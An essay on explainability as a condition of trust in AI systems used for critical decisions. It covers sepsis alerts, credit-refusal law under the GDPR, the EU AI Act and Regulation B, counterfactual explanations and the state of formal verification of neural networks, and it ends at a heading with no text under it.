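# Explainability as a condition of trust in AI systems that make critical decisions

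## Trust, explanation and the guarantees they are compared with

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a particular output. It became a practical concern when hospitals and lenders began to use machine learning. Programmers fit a machine-learning system to many past cases instead of writing its rules one by one, and often nobody, including its makers, can follow how it gets from a patient's records or a loan application to an answer. People who have to act on the answer commonly ask for reasons before they will trust it. They could instead ask for test results, a mathematical proof or an official certificate, and much of the debate is about whether any of these can substitute for the others.

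### A warning without a reason

In early 2019, doctors in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina were getting phone calls about a computer's predictions of sepsis, an inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), an account by the team that developed the tool, Sepsis Watch, reports that about one in ten of the hospital's sepsis patients died during their stay. The tool was built around a deep learning model, a network of many layers of simple calculations, which the team had developed from the records of 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, the model estimated each emergency patient's chance of meeting the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet showed the result as a coloured card, with red for high risk. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital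 read the patient's chart and phoned the doctor with the risk category.

The category came with no explanation. One nurse interviewed for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) described softening the call with details from the chart, such as the patient's cough or the tests and antibiotics the doctor had already ordered. Neither the nurse nor the doctor could tell whether these details had anything to do with the red card.

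A doctor in this position faces three questions that people often treat as one. Is the system reliable in general? Is this particular output right? What do the doctor and the hospital owe the person the decision affects?

A system can be reliable in general and still leave a single case uncertain. At Duke, roughly one in five adults admitted through the emergency department developed sepsis, which would be 200 in every 1,000 such patients. A hypothetical alarm that catches 90 per cent of true cases and goes off wrongly for 10 per cent of the other patients would flag 180 patients with sepsis and 80 without it, so about three alarms in ten would be false. Even if the hospital knew these rates exactly, a doctor phoned about one alarm would still not know whether that alarm was false.

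*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) describes a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation might reveal that the model tends to be right about some groups of credit applicants and wrong about others. A user could then anticipate when to believe it, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

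What people owe the person affected can remain an open question even when the other two have good answers. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) borrows an example in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Even if the ranking is correct and the system has an excellent record, the woman still has to decide, and her doctor cannot tell her why this operation is likely to do better than the alternatives. Holm argues that shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient deliberate together from the same information, requires more than telling the patient that the system is accurate. The stakes also differ between the people involved with the same system. A wrong credit score may leave a loan officer with a default, or deny an applicant a loan that she deserved.

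### The basic terms

A *critical decision* is one that, if wrong, can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or safety. Examples include whether to start treatment for sepsis and whether to send a defendant to prison.

A *black box* is a system whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even if they can inspect its code and parameters (the numbers set during fitting). A system can therefore be a black box without being secret. Even if Duke had printed every parameter of its sepsis model, a doctor reading them would have learned nothing more about the patient.

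An *explanation* is information about why a system produced a particular output, for someone who must use the output, check it or live with it. A lender gives one when it tells an applicant that two missed payments lowered her score. One of the two broad ways to get this information is to use an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. An example is a small decision tree in which a few yes-or-no questions about temperature, blood pressure and heart rate lead to a risk level. But Jacovi and Miller point out that a layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning about the task looks like gains little from being able to follow the tree.

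The other way is to keep the black box and add a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the output. Holm's example is a heat map over a lung image, with red on the areas that counted most towards the result and blue on those that counted less. Because the explanation comes from a separate method, one can always question its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects what produced the output.

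The guarantees compared with explanations also come in different kinds. *Validation* means testing a system's performance on cases like those it will meet in use, for example by running a sepsis model on the past records of the hospital that plans to install it and counting its hits and misses. According to Jacovi and Miller, such a test is meaningful only if the test data are accurate and representative, real-world conditions do not later drift too far from those data, and the score measures what the user cares about.

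*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. Engineers might prove that an insulin pump's controller never orders more than a set hourly dose, whatever glucose reading the sensor supplies within a given range. Testing the controller on a million readings would support the same claim but would not cover the readings that nobody tried. The proof covers only the property that the engineers wrote down, so the pump could still give a wrong dose within the limit.

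*Certification* is a finding by an authorised body that a product or person meets a set standard. For example, a medical board certifies a surgeon, and a regulator may approve a blood test. Sendak and colleagues note that most doctors have little insight into how laboratory tests work, but can use the results with confidence partly because the tests are regulated. How much assurance a certificate provides depends on the standard, which may require validation, proof, an explanation or none of these.

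### Reliance, trust and warranted trust

Philosophers mostly treat trust as a kind of reliance with something added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* attributes to Annette Baier the view that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but a friend who promised to wake her and did not bother has let her down. Philosophers disagree about what the added element is. Baier thought it was the other person's goodwill. Critics answer that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and Katherine Hawley proposed commitment instead. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who reliably brings too much lunch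 to work. A colleague may plan on eating the leftovers, but this is reliance rather than trust because the person who brings the lunch has made no commitment to share it.

A sepsis model has no goodwill and makes no promises. Holm concludes that an opaque system can be trustworthy only in the sense of being reliable, and that much talk of "trust in AI" is really about whether a clinician is justified in using the output. Jacovi and Miller keep the word but tie it to a "contract", a stated behaviour that the user expects the system to maintain. A user can trust a model under one contract, such as not discriminating by race, and distrust it under another, such as being correct about rare cases. They like the term partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. That seems right, and it suggests that the motives and commitments in the Duke case belong to the colleagues who built the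 model, tested it and undertook to monitor it. The doctor relies on the model and trusts, or does not trust, those colleagues.

Either sort of trust can be misplaced. Trust is *warranted* when it rests on good evidence that the person or system will do what the truster is counting on. Good evidence does not guarantee this, and a hospital might carefully validate a tool that still proves unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes rational trust from trust in someone who is in fact trustworthy.

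*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, an attitude of its users. Either can change without the other. For example, a hospital might try two sepsis alarms. One misses half the cases, but the staff follow it because it has a handsome screen and confident wording. The other catches nearly every case, but the staff ignore it because it looks crude and the doctors remember two patients it missed. Both mistakes harm patients. Jacovi and Miller use the word *misuse* for trust that exceeds trustworthiness and *disuse* for the reverse. They also propose a test in which researchers measure users' trust, secretly make the model worse or replace it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. If trust does not change, it did not depend on the model's performance.

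Nobody ran that test at Duke, but interviews there suggest that trust varied while the model stayed the same. Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses who worked with Sepsis Watch and seven emergency doctors. The nurses praised its accuracy. The doctors trusted it less, and one recalled at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a Sepsis Watch call. The nurses had received data on the programme's success, whereas several of the doctors were still asking for such feedback. Fifteen volunteers, four of whom had helped to design the programme, are a weak basis for generalising. The interviews also did not measure accuracy, so they cannot show which group judged it better.

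### Explaining an output and justifying it

When a doctor asks "why?", they may want to know what caused the output or whether there are grounds to think it reasonable. One of the Duke doctors said that a call from Sepsis Watch followed about an hour after any order for blood cultures, and guessed from outside the model that the order must weigh heavily in it. If the guess was right, it explained the alarms but did little to justify them, because the doctor had ordered the cultures on suspicion of infection and the alarm only reflected that suspicion. The nurse's chart review could provide grounds for treatment without explaining the score. A cough and an abnormal test result might be good reasons to treat the patient even if neither had affected the score.

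The computer scientist William Swartout built a research programme on this distinction. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) starts from how one physician consults another. The physician asks whether the expert considered some factor, or how much a finding mattered, and expects the expert to show that "sound medical principles and knowledge were used to obtain" the answer. Swartout wanted a medical program to be able to do the same, both explaining what it is doing and justifying why. He expected most physicians to reject a program that only took in data and returned an answer.

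Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommended doses of digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes how medical students and fellows tried the program in the spring of 1979 and asked him questions aloud. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout answered that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could not have given that answer, because it could only translate its own code into English. When asked about calcium, it reported that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the level in the blood was above 10, and to 1.00 otherwise.

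This is a complete and accurate account of the cause, but a physician can't learn from it whether the rule is a good one. The medical reason for the rule is that high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and together they can cause ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The programmers used this knowledge to write the rule but left it out of the program because the program ran well without it. Swartout compared the situation to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

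To fix this, he had a second program write the advisor and record the reasoning behind each step. This program used medical facts, such as the effects of calcium on the heart, and general principles, such as the rule that the dose should be lower if a patient has a condition that makes a drug's dangerous effects more likely. Starting from the goal of administering digitalis, it matched principles to facts and broke the goal into smaller steps until it reached operations a computer could execute. When a physician typed "why?" in response to a request for a calcium reading, the system looked up the principle and facts behind that step and printed them as a short medical argument.

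The remedy worked because somebody already knew the reasons and could record them. A deep learning model has no such record because nobody reasoned out its parameters. Medical knowledge of sepsis is also incomplete. Sendak and colleagues write that the condition has no universally accepted definition and that doctors only partly understand when and why it develops. Partly for that reason, the Duke team gave interpretability a lower priority than documentation and testing at their own hospital. Clinicians did use the resulting system, which is some evidence against Swartout's prediction about what physicians would accept. Their use of it does not address his demand about what a program should be able to provide.

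Holm names two positions on whether people may use a black box. He frames them for clinicians, but they apply to critical decisions in general. According to the Explanation View, using a black box for a critical decision is justified only if someone explains its outputs. According to the Validation View, adequate validation is enough, even without explanations.

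## When an explanation is required, and for whom

The law already requires explanations for some critical decisions. Most of these requirements help the affected person contest or change the outcome, help a professional assess it, or help an authority check the organisation responsible. An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another, because the people who need explanations know different things and make different choices.

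### What each recipient needs

The person affected is usually a layperson concerned with a single case. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two things this person might want. The first is *recourse*, or guidance for next time, which requires an explanation that mentions things the person can change. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for one. The second is *contestability*, which concerns the decision already made. The person needs grounds for demanding that the decision-maker revoke it, and according to Huang and Grote, these must show a possibility of error serious enough to start a review. The person may need to know about a mistake in their file, or about things they can't change, such as race or age.

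A doctor or loan officer has to decide in each case whether to follow the system's output. They know medicine or lending but usually not machine learning, so they need an explanation that connects the output with facts they can check, and some idea of where the system tends to go wrong. For example, if someone had confirmed the Duke doctor's guess about blood cultures, the doctor would have had a reason to discount the alarm. American law reflects the same concern by exempting some clinical software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

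A regulator, court or auditor wants to know whether the organisation followed the rules, often across thousands of cases. Checking this takes the formula, the test results, the logs of past outputs and similar material that few applicants or doctors could use. Specialists can read it, and because they are bound to secrecy, they can see what a company would not publish. Huang and Grote call the question at this level the *justification* of using the model at all. They assign the work to experts, and the public is entitled to assurance that it has been done properly.

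### A refused phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives rights mainly to the person affected by a decision. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of its preamble, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether the regulation had created a right to an explanation.

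The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer identified as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it had already told her it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally and that anything more was protected as a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling and CK had to sue again. The score the company had disclosed to her also indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal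 that she could not afford the contract.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data the company had processed, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

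The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

That list would be useful to an auditor, but the Court of Justice was concerned with what CK could understand. It held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice also required the company to explain how it had reached the assessment behind the refusal, if that assessment differed from the score it had disclosed.

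The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The words "actually applied" also require a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of credit scores in general would not be enough. The Court did not require the company to show that its principles were good. CK might learn that her address had lowered her score without learning whether an address helps predict if someone will pay a phone bill, which in Swartout's terms would be an explanation without a justification.

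The Court held that a company must give the information to the competent authority or court if it believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore found that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian provision that denied access as a rule whenever access would compromise a trade secret. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body about it.

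In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone. This largely prevented Dun & Bradstreet from arguing that the phone operator made the decision. But when a person really weighs the score against other evidence, the GDPR right may not apply.

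### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers more of these mixed decisions. It places duties on the *provider*, which develops a system, and on the *deployer*, which uses it. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, including employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices, and the Act treats certain AI systems in products covered by those laws as high-risk.

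Article 13 of the EU AI Act mainly serves the professionals who use a system. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy measured in testing and the circumstances likely to reduce it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require an explanation of every output. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output and override or stop it. It also mentions "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Together with Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, these articles require both validation and some interpretability, so a provider can't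 substitute one for the other.

Authorities get wider access. If they make a reasoned request, a provider must give them the documentation needed to show that the system meets the requirements, and any automatic logs it controls. This helps them check systems that have already passed conformity assessment, the Act's procedure for demonstrating compliance before sale.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on output from an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A bank would owe an explanation even if a loan officer signed off on each refusal, though the article applies only where other EU law does not already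 provide this right. The article also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient whose doctor relies on an AI reading of a scan might have no right under it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties. According to the National Law Review, the obligations for Annex III systems, such as those used for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems that are high-risk under Annex I. Articles 13 and 14 apply from these same dates.

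Whether Article 86 already applies is less clear. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the general application date except for provisions with their own dates, which suggests that the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The Act also generally exempts operators of systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. For now, an applicant refused by a fully automated system seems to have a firmer claim under the GDPR.

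Enforcement may also be weaker. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a list of infringements that does not include breaches of Article 86. Member states must set their own penalties for infringements not on the list. A person who gets no explanation can complain to the national market surveillance authority.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

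The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. A lender that refuses an application must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors the lender considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

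The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a table of points or a machine-learning model led to the refusal. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues Regulation B, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender can't pick the nearest reason on the agency's sample form if the real reason was something else. The Bureau can withdraw these circulars without changing the regulation they interpret. The binding duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the notice requirement there has no exception for machine learning. For this one type of decision, American law comes close to the Explanation View, because a lender must give reasons however well its model has been validated.

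### One refusal worked through

Huang and Grote describe a first-time buyer, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio is wrong, perhaps because the bank's data are out of date. The following version uses invented numbers and a simple table of points to show the whole calculation.

Aisha earns $5,000 a month. The bank's file records monthly debt payments of $2,250, or 45 per cent of her income, but this includes $500 for a car loan she has paid off. She actually pays $1,750, or 35 per cent. An applicant needs 210 points.

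| Factor | Aisha's record | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 14 months | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Deposit | 10% of price | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Payment history | No missed payments | 80 | 75 | None |
| **Total** | | **165** | **215** | |

Under one method that the commentary on Regulation B accepts, the bank compares the applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark and reports the factors on which she fell furthest behind them. The bank therefore gives two reasons: excessive obligations in relation to income, and length of employment.

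Both reasons accurately describe what the bank's system did. However, they omit the figure of 45 per cent, so Aisha may assume that the bank has her debts right and considers them too high. She also can't tell that one reason matters much more than the other. If a ratio of 35 per cent earns 70 points, correcting the file would raise her total to 215 and get her the mortgage. Staying in her job for years, at a maximum of 45 points, would only bring her to 185. The reasons also give her no evidence about whether time in a job predicts repayment well or how often the system is wrong.

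A machine-learning model makes it harder for the bank to give its reasons. The effect of a short time in a job might depend on the applicant's deposit and income, so the model may not assign each factor a separate number of points that the bank can use to identify the reasons. The bank would then need a post-hoc method to choose the reasons, and its notice would be accurate only if that method was faithful to the model.

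### The moral case for a right to explanation

These laws don't settle whether Aisha has a moral claim to more than a correct decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended such a claim in 2022. Huang and Grote report that she bases it on what she calls informed self-advocacy, and that she considers the ability to contest decisions central to it. Institutions make decisions that shape people's jobs, homes and finances. To pursue their own goals, people have to know enough about the rules to plan around them, and enough about particular decisions to object to mistakes rather than depend on the institution to notice them.

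One of her examples is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs after an algorithm used his personality test results. He might have known everything about his condition without realising that the tests had contributed to the rejections. An explanation that mentioned the tests would have given him something to investigate, and his case led to a discrimination lawsuit.

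Critics object that such a right sets a double standard. Human officials and committees often explain their decisions poorly or not at all, and it's not obvious why a decision should require more explanation because a computer was involved. Others doubt that laypeople have the statistical and specialist knowledge to use an explanation of an algorithm. In earlier work, Grote and Norbert Paulo favoured an approach closer to how societies regulate medicines, in which independent institutions establish that a model is safe. Huang and Grote now accept that explanations may be burdensome, but point out that the alternatives also have a drawback, because they leave the individual with no active part in the process.

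I think the double-standard objection is weaker than it looks in cases like Behm's. If employers gave no reasons for rejections before they bought the algorithm, that might be an argument for requiring more from human recruiters. The objection about understanding is harder to answer in general, because much depends on what kind of explanation people get.

### How far counterfactual explanations support a challenge

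The most popular candidate is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". To generate one automatically, a program searches for the input *x′* that minimizes the distance *d(x, x′)* from the applicant's data *x*, subject to the model's output *f(x′)* being the result the applicant wanted. The program only has to query the model, so the lender does not need to examine its internal workings. Most people can understand the resulting sentence, and the Court of Justice suggested that this sort of explanation might be enough for CK.

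Huang and Grote argue that counterfactual explanations work much better for recourse than for contesting a decision, mainly because many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal. In Aisha's case, a ratio of 35 per cent would have got her the mortgage. If we suppose that a 20 per cent deposit earns 70 points, that deposit and several more years in her job would also have got it for her, because the two changes together bring her to 215. The bank could truthfully give her either explanation. The first would prompt her to work out her own ratio and discover the error, whereas the second would lead her to save for a flat she could already afford.

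The distance measure does not solve this, because the smallest change may not be the most useful one for challenging a decision. Suppose a job applicant would have succeeded with one more year of experience, and would also have succeeded if he were white. Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if the program rates the extra year as the smaller change. An employer who chooses which counterfactual to release has an incentive to pick the one about experience. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection.

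Releasing all the relevant counterfactuals would be difficult. A model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have accepted as a white man. Checking race and sex separately would miss this. With two features there are three combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative value. The applicant may also need evidence beyond the counterfactuals. Behm would have had to show that his test results reflected his disorder and that the disorder did not affect his work. He had job reports to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

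Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The number is limited because unrestricted queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. They acknowledge that the scheme would be expensive, and that people who learn how a model works can game it, which is easier for those who are already well off. They have not tested the scheme. For errors like the one in Aisha's file, they recommend a much simpler remedy, in which the bank asks her to confirm her data and then runs the application again.

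The Court's suggestion in the CK case therefore has a problem, because a single counterfactual might satisfy a national court and still not serve the purpose the Court gave for the right to an explanation. European law offers some protection, since Article 15 separately entitles people to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. In Aisha's case, seeing that data would help her more than most explanations would.

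### If the system were proved accurate

Even if thorough testing showed that a system was right 95 per cent of the time, people could not tell from that figure whether their own case was one of the errors, as with the sepsis alarms. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classes as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be classed as high risk if he were not vegan. This makes sense for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which they describe as a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Once he knows that the prediction depends on his diet, he can argue that he is probably in the 5 per cent. He needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to make this argument, which supports the case for a helper, but he could not make it without the explanation.

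Under the stronger assumption that the system never makes a wrong prediction from correct data, complaints like Yaojun's would disappear, but Aisha's would remain because her data were wrong. People could still complain that the system predicts the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs, and a model could predict costs perfectly but rank patients badly by need. A decision can also rest on grounds that the law forbids, even if those grounds predict the outcome well. And a person with no complaint might still want to know how to get a different answer next year.

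The European rights fit this view. They depend on how the organisation made the decision and how seriously it affects the person, and neither the GDPR nor Article 86 contains an exception for accurate systems. The professional's claim to an explanation looks harder to defend if a system is nearly always right, because a loan officer who overrode such a system because of an explanation would usually be making a mistake.

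A defender of the Validation View could reply that none of the remaining complaints requires an explanation to the individual. People could check their own data, experts could check what the system predicts, and auditors could test it for forbidden grounds, including by running the counterfactuals that applicants cannot run themselves. I think this is right for many errors, which auditors would probably find better than applicants would. But Behm would still have to wait for an auditor to take an interest in personality tests, with no way to raise the matter himself. Whether people would still have a right to an explanation from a system with a perfect record depends largely on whether being able to challenge a decision matters to them apart from the errors it uncovers. Vredenburgh's argument gives a good reason to think that it does, although it does not settle how much an institution should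 have to spend on it.

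## What verification and certification establish, and where they are missing

No one could set aside complaints like Yaojun's without first showing that the hospital's model makes no mistakes on correct data. Even a mathematical proof usually establishes something much narrower than "the diagnosis is right", and many AI systems that doctors and courts use have no proof or certificate.

### A small proof

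A verification claim has the form: for every input *x* in a region *R*, the output *f(x)* satisfies a property *P*. When *f* is a neural network, it consists of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. The most common step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A very small network with two inputs and two of these units might be:

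*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Let *R* contain every input with *x*₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and let *P* be "*y* is at least 0.1".

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, works out the smallest and largest possible value at each step. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Neither can be negative, so the two units leave them unchanged. Subtracting the largest difference from the smallest sum gives a lower bound of 0 for *y*, and subtracting the smallest difference from the largest sum gives an upper bound of 0.8. These bounds are too loose to prove *P*.

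But *P* is true. Both units leave their inputs unchanged in this region, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The interval method could not show this because it treated the two units as independent. For *y* to reach 0, *x*₁ would have to be 0.4 in the first unit and 0.6 in the second. The method is *sound*, meaning that it never proves a false property, but it can fail to prove a true one.

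Cutting the region in half fixes this. If *x*₁ is between 0.4 and 0.5, the sum is at least 0.5 and the difference at most 0.4, so *y* is at least 0.1. If *x*₁ is between 0.5 and 0.6, the sum is at least 0.6 and the difference at most 0.5, so *y* is again at least 0.1. Every point in *R* belongs to one of the halves, so *P* holds throughout *R*. This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and continues until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

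### What verifiers can handle now

Larger networks are hard to verify mainly because they have units whose input could be positive or negative. If *x*₁ could fall to 0.2 in the example, *x*₁ − *x*₂ could be as low as −0.1, and the verifier would have to consider the second unit both on and off. With *k* such units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical constraints.

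*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking most of the combinations. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), it handles the weighted sums first, because linear constraints are easy to solve, and puts off the ReLU constraints until it needs them. It can often skip many of them. This made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before.

The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 units, five inputs and five possible advisories. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not report that the way is clear. ACAS Xu suits formal proof unusually well. Its few inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so a region of inputs can cover a class of encounters, and engineers can say which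 advice would be dangerous. Even so, some of the original proofs took days and others never finished.

Newer tools mostly combine branch and bound with faster ways of computing bounds (*SoK*, 2026). An annual competition compares them on the same problems and hardware. In the 2026 round, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). It did so for all 186 ACAS Xu problems, many of them in two or three seconds. Results on some of the other sets show how much its success depends on the type of network and property.

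| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Safe advice in a class of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Medical and chatbot-disclosure text classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for variations of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after changes to pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
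| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes to pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The tool proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but left many open for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more complicated non-linear steps, which are harder to bound tightly. The people who set the transformer problems had removed the easy ones, so 123 out of 200 is not a success rate for ordinary images. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, but the organisers had little chance of catching a false result because the selection had also removed most images with known counterexamples.

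The text classifiers are the closest of these to clinical use. One set of sentences came from medical questions to chatbots, and the other from people asking a chatbot whether it was human. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier then checked whether the network gave the same label everywhere in the box. The network failed this test for 61 per cent of the boxes, so the proof failed for most of the sentences. A point inside a box need not correspond to any actual sentence, so these failures do not necessarily mean that the network would label a real rewording differently.

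Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. In one of the harder sets, a network sorted small photographs into ten categories. It classified about 83.5 per cent correctly, and a verifier could prove that it stayed right under very small pixel changes for 66 per cent. When the researchers trained the same type of network to withstand changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of these photographs correctly.

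Verifying a language model is harder still, since the inputs are texts. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments called tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model might have to try all of them. An alternative is to check only small changes to the numbers that represent a given text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did this for GPT-2 and certified, for 40 per cent of 50 samples, that changes of up to 0.002 would not alter the next token. That result depended on a safety margin chosen by experiment. With a smaller margin, the method certified 54 per cent, but some of those wrongly. Current chatbots are far larger, and proofs about their medical advice are well out of reach.

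People also have to trust the program that does the proving. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier certification programs could approve outputs that were not stable, and presents a replacement with formally verified code. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, while the runner-up, which two researchers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results, so an answer very close to the limit can depend on the hardware and software.

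### The specification problem

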